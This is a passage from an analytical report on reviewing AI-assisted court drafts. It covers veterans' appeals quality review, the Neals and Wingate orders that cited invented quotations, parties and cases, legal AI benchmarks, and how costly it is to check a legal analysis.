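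Some agencies have maintained review better than others. At the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, supervisors review every appeal decision that an attorney drafts. At the immigration agency's appeals office, managers cut back supervisors' review of some officers' drafts as caseloads rose. Ho, Marcus and Ray learned this from interviews with officials, which describe what agencies do but don't measure how many errors get through.

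### A randomised test of quality review

The Board of Veterans' Appeals provides much stronger evidence. It decides disputes over veterans' benefits, mostly disability payments. Attorneys draft decisions for the Board's judges, who sign them. A veteran who loses can appeal to a separate federal court, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims.

In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme to measure its accuracy and to reduce the number of decisions the court overturned. A team of full-time staff attorneys read a random sample of between 5% and 10% of draft decisions before the Board issued them. The rest went out without this review. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft.

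Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, recognised that the Board had unintentionally been running an experiment. Drafts were chosen at random for a second reading, so the reviewed and unreviewed decisions should otherwise have been alike. If review worked, the reviewed decisions should have been appealed or reversed less often. The team obtained internal records on nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. One member, David Ames, had headed the review office and had come to suspect that its work was not helping veterans.

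They found no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. The large number of cases made the estimates precise, so a small sample cannot explain the result. In *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article on the website of the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Ho and his co-author David Marcus add that drafts the reviewers had passed as error-free were about as likely to lead to an appeal as drafts they had never seen. When veterans appealed such decisions, the court overturned them or sent them back about three-quarters of the time.

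The main explanation is that the reviewers used a very lenient standard. One common fault was a defective statement of reasons, meaning the decision did not adequately explain its conclusion. The reviewers identified this fault one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. If the court was right each time, the reviewers caught at most about 17% of these faults, and fewer if some of their own objections were mistaken.

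The team could hardly have expected such a review to reduce reversals by much. The Board reported an accuracy rate of between 91% and 95%, so the reviewers objected to between 5 and 9 drafts in every 100. Even if the judges had corrected all of those drafts perfectly, more than 90 would have gone out unchanged.

Ho and colleagues conclude that the programme was ineffective "likely by design". The same office had the conflicting jobs of correcting errors and producing the accuracy rate. Every recorded error made the Board look worse in its reports to Congress, and the rate could affect its funding. In SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, Ho calls this a conflict of interest familiar to social scientists. Ames says the Board was wasting some of its best attorneys on "an essentially arbitrary number".

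Several years later, the Board still defined errors narrowly. Curda (2023) described its rules to Congress in *VA Disability Benefits*, on behalf of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. Reviewers worked from checklists and looked only for errors that the Board called "undebatable", to respect the judge's discretion. A majority of the reviewing attorneys and their chief had to agree that something was an error before they could send the judge a memo. The judge could follow the recommendation, ask for reconsideration or leave the draft unchanged. Over the previous three financial years, the court had sent back about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed, often because the Board had not explained its findings adequately.

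Reviewers who follow this standard and object only to undebatable mistakes will rarely stop a sound draft, but they will pass most unsound ones. Lawyers can easily agree that a date is missing, but two careful lawyers may disagree about whether three sentences adequately explain why a judge disbelieved a doctor, because adequacy is a matter of degree. Yet the court sent cases back most often for inadequate explanation.

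Appeals are an imperfect measure of the quality of Board decisions. Veterans choose which decisions to appeal and presumably pick weaker ones. Many cases also go back to the Board without a judge's ruling, because the veteran's representative and the government's lawyers agree that the Board made a mistake. So the three-quarters figure does not mean that three-quarters of all Board decisions were wrong. But Ho, Marcus and Ray report that errors occurred in decisions nobody appealed at a rate indistinguishable from the overall rate. The main comparison does not depend on which cases veterans appeal, since the reviewed and unreviewed groups faced the same veterans and the same court.

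The experiment tested a second review, which came after a judge had signed the draft. It shows that many drafts passed both a judge and a specialist team before a court found them defective, but it does not directly measure how well judges review. The Board's judges had little time to review each draft. Ho and Marcus write that a judge had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, and that a typical file ran to thousands of pages. In a 40-hour week with no other duties, that leaves 80 to 96 minutes per case. One judge told the researchers that he had to sign decisions he would never have signed in earlier years.

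The Board's reviewers were experienced and might have found many more faults under a stricter standard, so their record doesn't show that lawyers cannot spot faults in a draft. The failure was in the procedure, in which the institution had reasons not to find errors. Courts that adopt AI drafting could face a similar conflict. A court that has paid for a tool and announced it publicly will usually report on the tool's performance itself, and each fault its reviewers record makes the purchase look worse.

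The result also weakens the idea that human drafting sets a high standard for AI to meet. Marcus has since extended his argument from agencies to civil courts. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) describe a civil justice system in which many people have no lawyer, and they call its rate of wrong decisions "constitutionally intolerable". They argue that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, should cover how courts organise themselves to decide large numbers of cases accurately. If the people who now draft for courts make many mistakes, an AI system could pass Volokh's test and still produce drafts that need careful review.

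### When the winning side writes the findings

Trial judges also sign text written by people who have a stake in the case. After a trial without a jury, the judge must issue findings of fact, and many judges ask the winning side's lawyer to propose them. The leading federal decision on this practice is *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985).

Phyllis Anderson sued a city in North Carolina for sex discrimination after it hired a man as its recreation director. The trial judge announced in a short memorandum that she had won, and asked her lawyer to draft the findings. The city objected to the draft at length, and the judge's final findings differed considerably from it. An appeals court nonetheless criticised how the judge had prepared the findings, examined them with special care and ruled for the city.

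The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It criticised judges who adopt a party's findings word for word, and it warned that lawyers who know they have won may exaggerate. But it held that even findings copied verbatim are the court's own, and that an appeals court may set them aside only if they are "clearly erroneous". Appeals judges may not do so just because they would have weighed the evidence differently. In Anderson's case the Supreme Court saw no reason to doubt that the findings were the trial judge's own considered conclusions.

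*Anderson* settles the legal effect of a judge's signature but doesn't establish whether the judge checked the draft. It makes careful checking at the trial stage more important, because once a judge has signed a doubtful finding of fact, the losing party has to overcome the appeals court's deference to overturn it. The decision concerned findings that a party had drafted, but its reasoning could extend to AI drafts, because the findings are the court's no matter who wrote them.

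The details that reassured the Supreme Court are a useful guide to real review. The judge had decided the case and set out a framework before the lawyer wrote anything, the other side had criticised the draft, and the judge had changed it substantially. A judge working with an AI system can easily decide the case and set a framework first, and can rewrite the draft with some effort. Criticism from the other side is harder to arrange, because the parties can object to a tentative ruling at the hearing but never see a bench memo. An AI system that has been told the outcome may also slant its draft much as a winning lawyer would, and the judge may not expect this as they would from a lawyer.

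### How an AI system differs from a clerk

A judge who has learned a clerk's weak points has to start again when that clerk leaves. A court could build a much better record of an AI system's faults by testing it on hundreds of cases the court has already decided, which no clerk could work through. This favours the AI draft in principle, but only if the court runs the test, reports the results honestly and repeats it when the underlying model changes. Judges who start using a new tool today usually have no such record.

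A judge can also ask a clerk why a memo leaves out a precedent, and the clerk can say that she read it and thought it irrelevant, or admit that she never found it. Either answer helps the judge decide what to check next. An AI system's answer is less useful because its explanation may not describe how it produced the draft. Its advantage is that a judge can easily have it write the opposite opinion, and *Sanders* shows why a judge might want to read one. On omissions, however, a clerk is more helpful because she can raise a doubt that nobody asked about, as Schlegel's did.

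Personal accountability is another reason to trust a clerk's draft over an AI's. Clerks have reputations to protect and careers that may depend on the judge's recommendation, and a judge can dismiss one who invents a citation. A software company can lose a contract, but nobody there is personally accountable for a particular memo. The judge is responsible for the order in both cases. In 2025, the federal judges Julien Neals and Henry Wingate had to answer for faulty orders that their staff had used AI to draft. But formal responsibility does not ensure careful review. Judges at the Board of Veterans' Appeals signed every decision even though they did not have time to read the files.

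Judges can also choose clerks who will disagree with them. Bonica and colleagues note that Justice Antonin Scalia, a conservative, often hired a liberal "counter-clerk", perhaps because he valued the opposing view. Each judge hires different clerks, so one clerk's blind spot affects one judge for one year. If many courts buy tools that run on the same few models, a blind spot in one model could affect drafts in all of them. Even the small influence that Bonica and colleagues measured would matter more if it pushed every court in the same direction. However, researchers can test a model for a political slant much more easily than they can test clerks. Bonica and colleagues had to infer the views of 1,599 clerks from their donations.

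Clerks and AI systems also make different kinds of mistakes. A tired clerk may misread a statute or stop reading a long transcript too early. Judges have seen these mistakes for decades, and most made them as young lawyers. An AI system does not tire, and its page references make statements about the evidence easier to check. But its errors follow a pattern less familiar to judges, who cannot tell from the polished prose where to look for them.

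The number of drafts may matter most. A clerk may need days to write a bench memo, which limits how many drafts reach the judge. An AI system removes that limit, and the effect depends on how the court uses the time saved. Suppose a judge has 30 hours a week to read drafts. With 10 drafts, she can spend three hours on each, enough to open the main cases and look at the disputed evidence. With 30 drafts, she has one hour for each. If the AI drafts contain half as many faults as the clerks' drafts, but she catches a much smaller share of them in the shorter time, more faulty orders may go out than before.

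Klapper expects the saved hours to go into deciding cases. The Board of Veterans' Appeals shows that an institution with a backlog may instead use them to increase output. Its judges decided 52,661 cases in 2017 and 85,288 in 2018, an increase of 62%. In 2017, about 100 of its staff attorneys told congressional committees that they had lost confidence in the Board, partly because higher production quotas were interfering with accurate decisions. The Board kept reporting that 94% of its decisions were accurate.

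## What AI legal drafts get wrong

A judge with less time for each draft needs drafts with fewer faults, or faults she can spot faster. The evidence on the faults in AI drafts comes from tests comparing AI systems' legal work with lawyers' work, and from a handful of faulty orders courts have issued since 2025. In the tests, AI tools answered short research questions better than the average lawyer, but did worse than a strong human candidate at long written analysis. The faulty orders contain invented cases, quotations and people. They probably give a misleading picture of the most common faults, because an invented case is much easier to discover, and to blame on AI, than an omitted precedent.

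### Short research questions

Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, published two comparisons of AI tools with lawyers in 2025. For the first, in February, law firms helped create more than 500 samples of everyday legal work, such as summarising a document or answering questions about it. LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) reported that one tool, Oliver, beat the lawyers at both tasks. The lawyers did better at research in EDGAR, the US government's database of company filings, scoring 70.1% to Oliver's 55.2%.

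The second comparison, Vals AI's *VLAIR* report of October 2025, covered legal research. Vals AI put 200 questions about US law to three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT. All four scored higher than the lawyers and finished within four points of one another, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). On these questions, the specialised legal products had little advantage over a general chatbot. The two reports used different tasks, so they don't show how much AI improved at legal research between February and October.

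The lawyers in the October test came from a US law firm and worked without generative AI. Vals AI meant them to represent the average lawyer, which is close to the standard Volokh proposed. But Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) points out that key vendors did not take part, and that at least one major vendor took part but kept its results private. If vendors tend to withhold bad results, the published scores make legal AI look better than it is.

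Answering a research question is also only part of writing a bench memo. The writer must read the record, address both sides' arguments and decide which issues matter. A tool could state the legal standard correctly and then apply it to a payment date it had misread.

Earlier evidence on specialised tools was less favourable. A 2025 article in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* found that vendors had overstated the reliability of several AI legal research tools (cited in FedScoop's *Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say*). The Vals AI results do not settle whether the vendors have since fixed the problem, because a tool can outscore the average lawyer overall and still sometimes invent a source, which very few lawyers do.

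All these results concern products from 2025, and developers have replaced many of the underlying models since. Current tools probably score higher.

### Long written analysis

A bench memo is more like a long exam answer than a short research question. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Gemma 3 27B on the exam that lawyers must pass before they can file cases in the Supreme Court of India. The team, from the Indian legal-technology organisation Adalat AI, gave the models the same questions that the top-scoring human candidate had answered in 2023. Five lawyers who already held the qualification graded the models' and the candidate's answers without being told which ones a human had written.

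All five graders gave the human candidate the highest total across three papers. On average, the human received 228 marks, Gemini 203, DeepSeek 169 and Gemma 150. The gap between the human and Gemini ranged from 9 marks to 50, depending on the grader.

Gemini almost matched the human on professional ethics, averaging 72.0 marks to the human's 72.4. It was about 13 marks behind on court procedure and 12 behind on leading cases, the exam paper that tests knowledge of important precedents. One grader gave the two leading-cases scripts equal marks, and the other four put Gemini between 12 and 18 marks lower. These marks are hard to reconcile with Juvekar and colleagues' description of the leading-cases result as a statistical tie.

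Gemini lost marks when it had to choose which law mattered and explain how it applied. It did not lack legal knowledge in general, since it scored higher on average than the top human candidates on four multiple-choice law exams, two of which Delhi uses to recruit judges.

The graders' comments describe the faults, and several match parts of the quality list:

- The models left out controlling precedents. One discussed curative petitions, a last-resort request to the Indian Supreme Court to reconsider a decision, without citing the leading case on them.
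- They cited peripheral cases incorrectly.
- They named a relevant case but did not explain why it mattered to the question. Juvekar and colleagues call this "manufacturing authorities", a confusing label, since the cases are real.
- They wrote at length about matters that nobody had asked about. The graders called this "slop".

Judges have seen some of these faults in their own chambers, such as the irrelevant pages in Rodriguez's test and the mootness issue missing from Schlegel's memo. Irrelevant text takes up the reviewer's time and can hide an omission, even though it does not make a draft wrong.

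Juvekar and colleagues left the exam's drafting paper out of the scores. In a pilot, Gemini's draft broke so many of the court's formatting rules that the examiner said it could not be graded. Formatting errors are the least worrying of the faults described here, because a court can build its templates into the software.

The study probably understates what a court's tool can do today. The models had one attempt and could not search, whereas a retrieval system might have found the missing precedents. The study also compared them with the best candidate in the exam, not an average one. The blinding was imperfect too. Graders noticed that some answers opened with phrases such as "As an aspiring Advocate on Record", which a human candidate would be unlikely to write. A grader who guessed that a script came from a machine may have marked it more harshly. Volokh's test would have the same weakness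 if the retired judges on his panel learned to recognise a model's style.

### Results that depend on who argues better

A draft can also recommend the wrong result because one side gave the system better material. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which some language models argued cases and others decided them. The researchers wanted to know whether the advocates won through the content of their arguments or through fluent writing.

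The researchers gave some advocate models a summary of the arguments from the original case and left others to think of their own. The advocate with the summary won more often in all eight head-to-head comparisons, which covered two advocate models and four deciding models. The summary helped GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, more than it helped GPT-5.1. In 14 of 20 set-ups, the deciding models were also harder to sway when the advocates had the original arguments. The researchers conclude that legal content explains at least part of the persuasion.

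This is somewhat reassuring, since a system that responded only to style would be useless to a court. But if a model deciding a case responds to better arguments, it will favour whichever side supplies them. If an unrepresented litigant misses her best argument, a good law clerk may find it for her, but an AI system that relies on the filings may not. Rodriguez suspected that the number of briefs on each side had swayed his tool in a similar way. The experiment doesn't show how often persuasion led to a wrong result, because persuasion can also lead a model to the right one.

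### How small error rates add up

When FedScoop asked Perplexity, an AI search company, about a faulty court order, a spokesperson said that the company tested accuracy daily and that the tool was "1.84% inaccurate" that day. The company did not explain what it had counted. Even if that rate held for legal work, it would be a problem in long documents.

Suppose a draft makes n statements that a reviewer could check, and each has the same probability p of being wrong, independently of the others. The probability that the draft contains at least one error is

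P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each statement has an independent 1.84% chance of being wrong, a draft with 50 statements has about a 60% chance of containing at least one error. To bring that chance down to 5%, the error rate per statement would have to fall to about 0.1%.

Real errors are not independent. A system that confuses two witnesses may get ten statements wrong at once, so the errors would cluster in fewer drafts. Many errors are also too minor to make a careful judge refuse to sign. Still, the calculation shows how a tool can be accurate on nearly every sentence yet regularly produce drafts that need correcting. It also means a court cannot judge a vendor's accuracy figure without knowing whether it refers to sentences, answers or whole drafts.

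### Two orders that went out by mistake

The best-documented faulty orders come from two federal trial judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi. Both later answered questions from Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee.

On 30 June 2025, Judge Neals issued an opinion that let shareholders proceed with a lawsuit against CorMedix, a drug company. Neals (2025) explained in a letter that a law-school intern had used ChatGPT for the legal research, without telling anyone and against the rules of both his chambers and the law school. An early draft then went onto the docket, the court's official file, before the usual review.

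CorMedix's lawyers listed the errors in a letter to the court on 22 July. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, the opinion misstated the outcomes of three cases, describing decisions that helped the shareholders' argument when the courts had dismissed the claims. For one of them, it also apparently gave the wrong court and year, and it relied on internal emails that the real decision never discussed. The lawyers also listed at least five quotations that did not appear in the decisions cited for them, and two statements that the opinion wrongly attributed to the company's side.

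All three cases exist, so a reviewer who checked only for invented cases would have passed them. The reviewer had to open the decisions and see who won to find the fault. Meanwhile, lawyers in a separate shareholder suit had cited the opinion to support their case. They agreed to withdraw the reference after the other side pointed out some of the errors.

Judge Neals withdrew the opinion the day after CorMedix's lawyers wrote. On 19 August he issued a new one, which again allowed the lawsuit to proceed (Grassley 2025). Much of the support in the withdrawn opinion was false, but Neals still considered its result correct after proper review. A reviewer who asked only whether the result seemed right would have approved the withdrawn opinion.

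Wingate's order had different faults. On 20 July 2025 he issued a temporary restraining order, a short-term block, against a Mississippi law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and universities. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, describes what an appeals court later found in it:

- It named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case and two officials, as defendants, whom nobody had sued in those roles.
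- It cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record.
- It attributed four phrases to the law that are not in its text.
- It claimed, without evidence, that the law had already led three colleges or universities to cancel programmes.

One of the 11 was the Mississippi Library Association, according to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026). Most of these errors concern the record rather than the case law. The parties could spot them immediately because they knew who was in the lawsuit. The state's lawyers reported the errors two days after the order, and Wingate replaced it the next day. He removed the original from the public docket and later called its errors "clerical", a word that Grassley (2025) criticised in a letter to him.

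Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity to compile public information from the docket. As in New Jersey, an early draft had gone out by mistake without the usual review. He used "clerical" to mean that his chambers had failed to confirm some facts, and he maintained that the core legal reasoning was sound. Both judges said they had since tightened their procedures.

If the judges' accounts are right, nobody carried out the normal review of the two orders, so they show what an unreviewed AI-assisted draft can contain but not what a reviewer would miss. We have only the judges' word that the review was skipped, but the faults were so obvious that it is plausible.

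Neals admitted that his intern had used ChatGPT for research, and Wingate admitted that his clerk had used Perplexity to help with drafting, but neither judge traced every fault to the AI tool. That the tools produced the false quotations and the missing witnesses is therefore an inference, though a strong one. Before either judge had admitted anything, the former federal judge Shira Scheindlin said in the ABA Journal's *Who or what is to blame* that she was almost certain AI was responsible. She had never heard of a judge or law clerk making up a case name or a quotation.

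### The invented case that survived a correction

Wingate's replacement order is better evidence about review, because his chambers issued it just after the state's lawyers had warned of serious errors. It still cited a nonexistent case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, as a 1974 decision of the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court.

The news site Mississippi Today questioned the citation on 28 July 2025, five days after Wingate filed the replacement. Two days later, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025) repeated the point to a large audience of lawyers. On 19 August, Wingate found that the law conflicted with the First Amendment and granted a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law until the court makes its final ruling. His *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District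 Court for the Southern District of Mississippi, 2025) still incorporated the corrected restraining order by reference, including its citation of the invented case.

The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, which heard argument on 31 August 2026. Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a partisan commentary, quotes the appeals court as writing that the citation came to light at that hearing. By then it had been public knowledge for 13 months. An outsider had caught the error within a week, but this did not affect the case until a court took notice.

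On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit threw out the injunction in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* and ordered that another judge take over the case. It did not sanction Wingate or decide whether the law is constitutional. The ruling allows parts of the law to take effect, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026).

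Judge Jerry Smith's opinion criticises Wingate's legal reasoning as well as the invented material. National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) quotes passages in which Smith wrote that Wingate accepted the plaintiffs' claims while barely considering the state's arguments. He also wrote that Wingate overlooked the possibility that some of the challenged provisions ban only discrimination that is already unlawful. If Smith is right, the orders were also incomplete and poorly reasoned.

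These criticisms are weaker evidence about AI than the invented case. In his letter, Wingate admits AI use only in the July restraining order, and the Fifth Circuit did not establish whether AI played any part in the reasoning it condemned. Smith suggested, "being charitable", that an AI agent might have been responsible. Lawyers can also disagree about the merits of his criticism, but not about whether a nonexistent case is real. Judge Catharina Haynes, the third member of the panel, joined only the final paragraph, which threw out the injunction and reassigned the case.

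*Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* (Vance and Bose, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, conceded at the hearing that the errors were serious but argued that AI had not told Wingate to grant the order. That may well be true, but Wingate had removed the false facts from the order without explaining why the conclusion still held, and the Fifth Circuit gave this as one reason for reassigning the case. A reviewer who deletes a false statement that supplied a reason for the result also has to check whether the remaining reasons are sufficient.

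### Admitted and suspected faults

Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a third judge, in an Oklahoma state court, told a state investigator he had used ChatGPT for research, and that an order he drafted cited two cases that do not exist. This judge used the tool himself, whereas in Mississippi and New Jersey a member of staff did.

A judge can also come under suspicion when a ruling contains no known fault. Judge Edith Jones's footnote about Rodriguez did not identify an invented case or a false quotation. Legal Tech Monitor's *A Curious Footnote Misses the Point on Judicial Use of AI* (2026) argues that the source she cited shows Rodriguez using AI responsibly. The footnote is evidence of concern about AI in chambers and should not be counted as an AI error.

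The New Jersey and Mississippi orders show how differently faults come to light:

| Document | Fault | Is AI the cause? | Who noticed first | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neals's opinion | False quotations; misstated outcomes of real cases | AI research admitted; link to each fault inferred | The losing side's lawyers | 22 days after it was issued |
| Wingate's first order | Wrong parties; declarations not in the record; words not in the law | AI drafting help admitted; link to each fault inferred | The losing side's lawyers | 2 days after it was issued |
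| Wingate's corrected order | One invented case | Suspected | Journalists | Within 5 days of filing |
| Wingate's restraining orders and injunction | Weak reasoning, according to two appeals judges | Not established | The state argued on appeal that the injunction was wrong | During the appeal |

The judge's chambers were not the first to publicly identify the fault in any of these cases. Chambers may catch other such faults, but one caught before the order goes out leaves no public trace. The fake cases in one law clerk's AI memo, for example, are known only because a judge mentioned them in a survey.

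### Why invented cases dominate the public record

The public can learn of an AI fault in a court order only if everyone in chambers misses it and someone outside notices it, has a reason to object, and connects it with AI. People outside chambers are more likely to notice invented citations than other faults, to have a reason to object to them, and to connect them with AI.

Invented cases are easy to notice because anyone with access to a legal database can search for the case name and find nothing. A reader must open a real case to see that it does not support the sentence citing it. A reader can notice that a draft omits a controlling precedent only by already knowing the precedent or finding it. A flaw in the reasoning may take an expert hours to establish, and another expert may disagree.

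Invented citations also point to AI. Scheindlin's inference worked because human clerks almost never make up cases. But clerks do overlook precedents and misread records, so if an AI draft leaves out an important case and the judge signs it, an appeals court will probably treat the omission as an ordinary legal mistake, and nobody will ask whether the chambers used AI. Nothing in Schlegel's memo would have identified it as machine-written.

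The main public counts have the same bias. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a database of court orders about AI-hallucinated content. In a February decision against a lawyer, the Fifth Circuit (2026) noted that the database included 239 cases of hallucination by US lawyers. The database shows that invented material keeps appearing in court filings, but because it tracks hallucinations, it cannot show how often AI drafts omit an argument or apply the wrong standard.

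Suppose courts issue 1,000 orders with AI help, of which ten cite an invented case and 100 omit a controlling precedent. If the public learns of half the invented cases but connects only 2% of the omissions with AI, it will hear about five invented cases and two omissions. Invented cases will seem more than twice as common as omissions, although omissions are ten times as common. Nobody has measured the real proportions.

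Who the parties are can also affect whether errors are caught. In *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, a speech published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, Grassley pointed out that both 2025 orders came from cases with sophisticated parties who had the money and legal talent to challenge the orders. He feared that the same errors might never have surfaced if they had affected a poor or unrepresented litigant. With default judgments, there may be no one on the losing side to read the order closely.

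The winning side has little reason to look for faults. In both 2025 cases, the losing side wrote to the court, and CorMedix's lawyers did so without asking Neals to reconsider his decision. Many losing parties might not report errors if they did not expect the result to change.

The known incidents cannot provide an error rate, because the count of faulty orders is incomplete and nobody knows how many orders judges or their staff have prepared with AI. The incidents are also weak evidence about the drafting tools that courts are now buying, because the staff in New Jersey and Mississippi and the Oklahoma judge all used general-purpose products. If the source links in tools like Learned Hand make invented cases rarer, a larger share of the remaining faults will be omissions and weak reasoning, which outsiders are least likely to report.

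## How checking a legal draft differs from checking other drafts

A court depends mainly on its own reviewer to find missing precedents and weak arguments. Reviewers of AI drafts in some other fields have much better means of checking. A programmer can run the code, and a mathematician can sometimes have software verify a proof. Software can also check parts of a legal analysis, such as whether a cited case exists, but the parts that take longest to check still need someone who knows the law and has read the file.

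### Code, proofs, summaries and advertisements

Programmers check code with tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Tests usually take seconds or minutes, but they catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source software review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a human or an AI system had written each change. After allowing for inconsistency in their decisions, METR estimated that they would reject about half of the changes that passed. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, and others did not fix the problem or broke something else. The AI systems dated from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt, with no chance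 to respond to comments. So even code needs a human reader, but the tests remove many bad drafts before that reader starts.

Mathematical proofs can have an even stronger check. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, asked AI systems to settle 68 unsolved conjectures in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every step. If the software accepts a proof, the proof is valid. The software cannot confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question, so Bloom, a mathematician, reviewed the statements that software had translated into Lean. Most mathematics is still written in ordinary prose, which takes far more work to check. In another project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, 30 experts reviewed 39 prose proofs, with two or three reviewing each proof.

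A summary is correct if it matches its source and leaves out nothing important. Anyone who understands the source can check this by reading it, but people make mistakes here too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinicians' notes on medical consultations with the transcripts. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered, though the standard was stricter than good medical practice, because a doctor can sensibly leave some details out of a short note. An error in a summary may go unnoticed until someone relies on the summary or goes back to the source.

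Advertisers can judge marketing text without an expert, because they want a response and can measure it. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) compared two AI writing tools over ten weeks with nearly 35,000 advertisers. Advertisers who had the new tool got 6.7% more clicks per view. Clicks are a stand-in for sales, which are too rare to measure as precisely. Smaller tests can be faster, such as the two-day ad campaigns described in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025). Any factual claims in an advertisement still need a separate check.

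| Draft | What counts as correct | Who can tell | How fast | When an error shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | It does its job and breaks nothing else | A computer, for what the tests cover; a programmer for the rest | Seconds or minutes for the tests; longer for a reader | At once if a test covers it; otherwise in use |
| Formal proof | Every step follows, and the statement matches the question | Software for the steps; a mathematician for the statement | Quickly, once the proof is in formal language | At once for a bad step; possibly much later for a wrong statement |
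| Summary | It matches the source and omits nothing important | Anyone who understands the source | As long as the source takes to read | When someone relies on it or rereads the source |
| Marketing text | The audience responds | The audience, through clicks and sales | Days or weeks | During or after the campaign |
| Legal analysis | The law and the record support it, and nothing important is missing | A lawyer who knows the law and has read the file | Minutes to days, depending on the fault | On appeal, in a later case, or never |

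A bench memo combines several of these tasks. Its account of the facts is a summary, and its legal argument is closer to a prose proof than to a formal one. It may also persuade its reader, but persuasion does not make a memo correct, though it is roughly what makes an advertisement good.

### Six checks, from cheapest to most expensive

A reviewer can ask six questions about a passage of legal analysis. In rough order of cost, they are:

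1. Does the case exist? The reviewer looks it up in a legal database.
2. Is the quotation exact? The reviewer searches the decision for the quoted words.
3. Does the case support the claim? The reviewer reads the relevant part of the decision to see what the court decided and on what facts.
4. Does the draft state the record fairly? Opening the cited page shows whether a witness said something. Finding out whether other evidence contradicts it means reading more of the file.
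5. Is contrary authority missing? The reviewer has to search for it, and the search has no natural end. An hour without results may mean that nothing exists, or that the reviewer used the wrong search terms.
6. Is the framing right? A memo can give a good answer to the wrong question, as Schlegel's did when it analysed a case that was moot. To find this out, the reviewer has to redo much of the analysis.

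Software can do the first two checks and help with the third. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) lists Clearbrief, CiteRight and Lexis+ AI among the products that check citations in AI drafts. The last three checks take much longer, and faster drafting does not shorten them. Rodriguez's voting-rights case took ten months and ended in a 140-page opinion, according to eDiscovery Today. The AI tool later took minutes to produce the kind of first draft that had taken his team weeks. He could judge that draft quickly because he had already spent ten months on the case.

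The following illustration shows how the costs add up. The paragraph, its case and its people are invented, and so are the minutes.

> A warehouse is not liable for water damage unless the customer reported the leak in writing within ten days or the warehouse already knew of it. *Harlow v. Pike Storage*. Written notice "gives the warehouse a fair chance to prevent further loss." *Id.* Ms Reyes found the leak on 3 March and reported it in writing on 20 March. The warehouse manager testified that he had not known of it before then (transcript, page 41). The court should grant summary judgment for the warehouse.

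| Check | What the reviewer finds | Assumed minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | *Harlow* is in the database, as a decision of the state's supreme court | 1 |
| Quotation | The words are exact | 2 |
| Support | *Harlow* states this rule and applied it to similar facts | 12 |
| Record | The manager did say this. On page 58, a night guard says he saw the leak on 5 March and wrote it in his log. The memo does not mention him | 30 |
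| Contrary authority | In a later case about a parking garage, the same court held that a company knows what its employees learn on duty | 60 |
| Framing | The memo asks whether the manager knew. It should have asked whether the company knew | 120 |

The recommendation is wrong. If the guard is telling the truth, the warehouse knew about the leak on 5 March, so the case should not end without a trial. Yet the paragraph passes the first three checks, which take 15 of the 225 minutes. The fourth check turns up the guard, but a reviewer who has accepted the memo's question may think the guard doesn't matter. If the garage case never cites *Harlow*, the reviewer would not find it by looking up *Harlow* in a citator, which lists the later decisions that cite a case.

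A reviewer with one hour for this paragraph could finish the first four checks in 45 minutes, leaving 15 minutes for a search that takes 60. A reviewer who already knew the rule about employees might spot the fault in seconds. Reviewing a whole memo would also take less time per paragraph than this total suggests, because the reviewer reads the file once for all the paragraphs. Even so, a reviewer who runs out of time will usually have skipped the last checks, which in this example are the ones that show the recommendation is wrong.

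### Searching for what is missing

The answer to a legal question is often in a document that does not resemble the question. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested search methods on 876 real questions about South Korean fire-safety law and used the fire agency's answers to identify the relevant provisions. One person asked whether an open-air corridor counts towards a building's floor area. The fire-safety decree uses the term "floor area", but a decree about buildings defines it.

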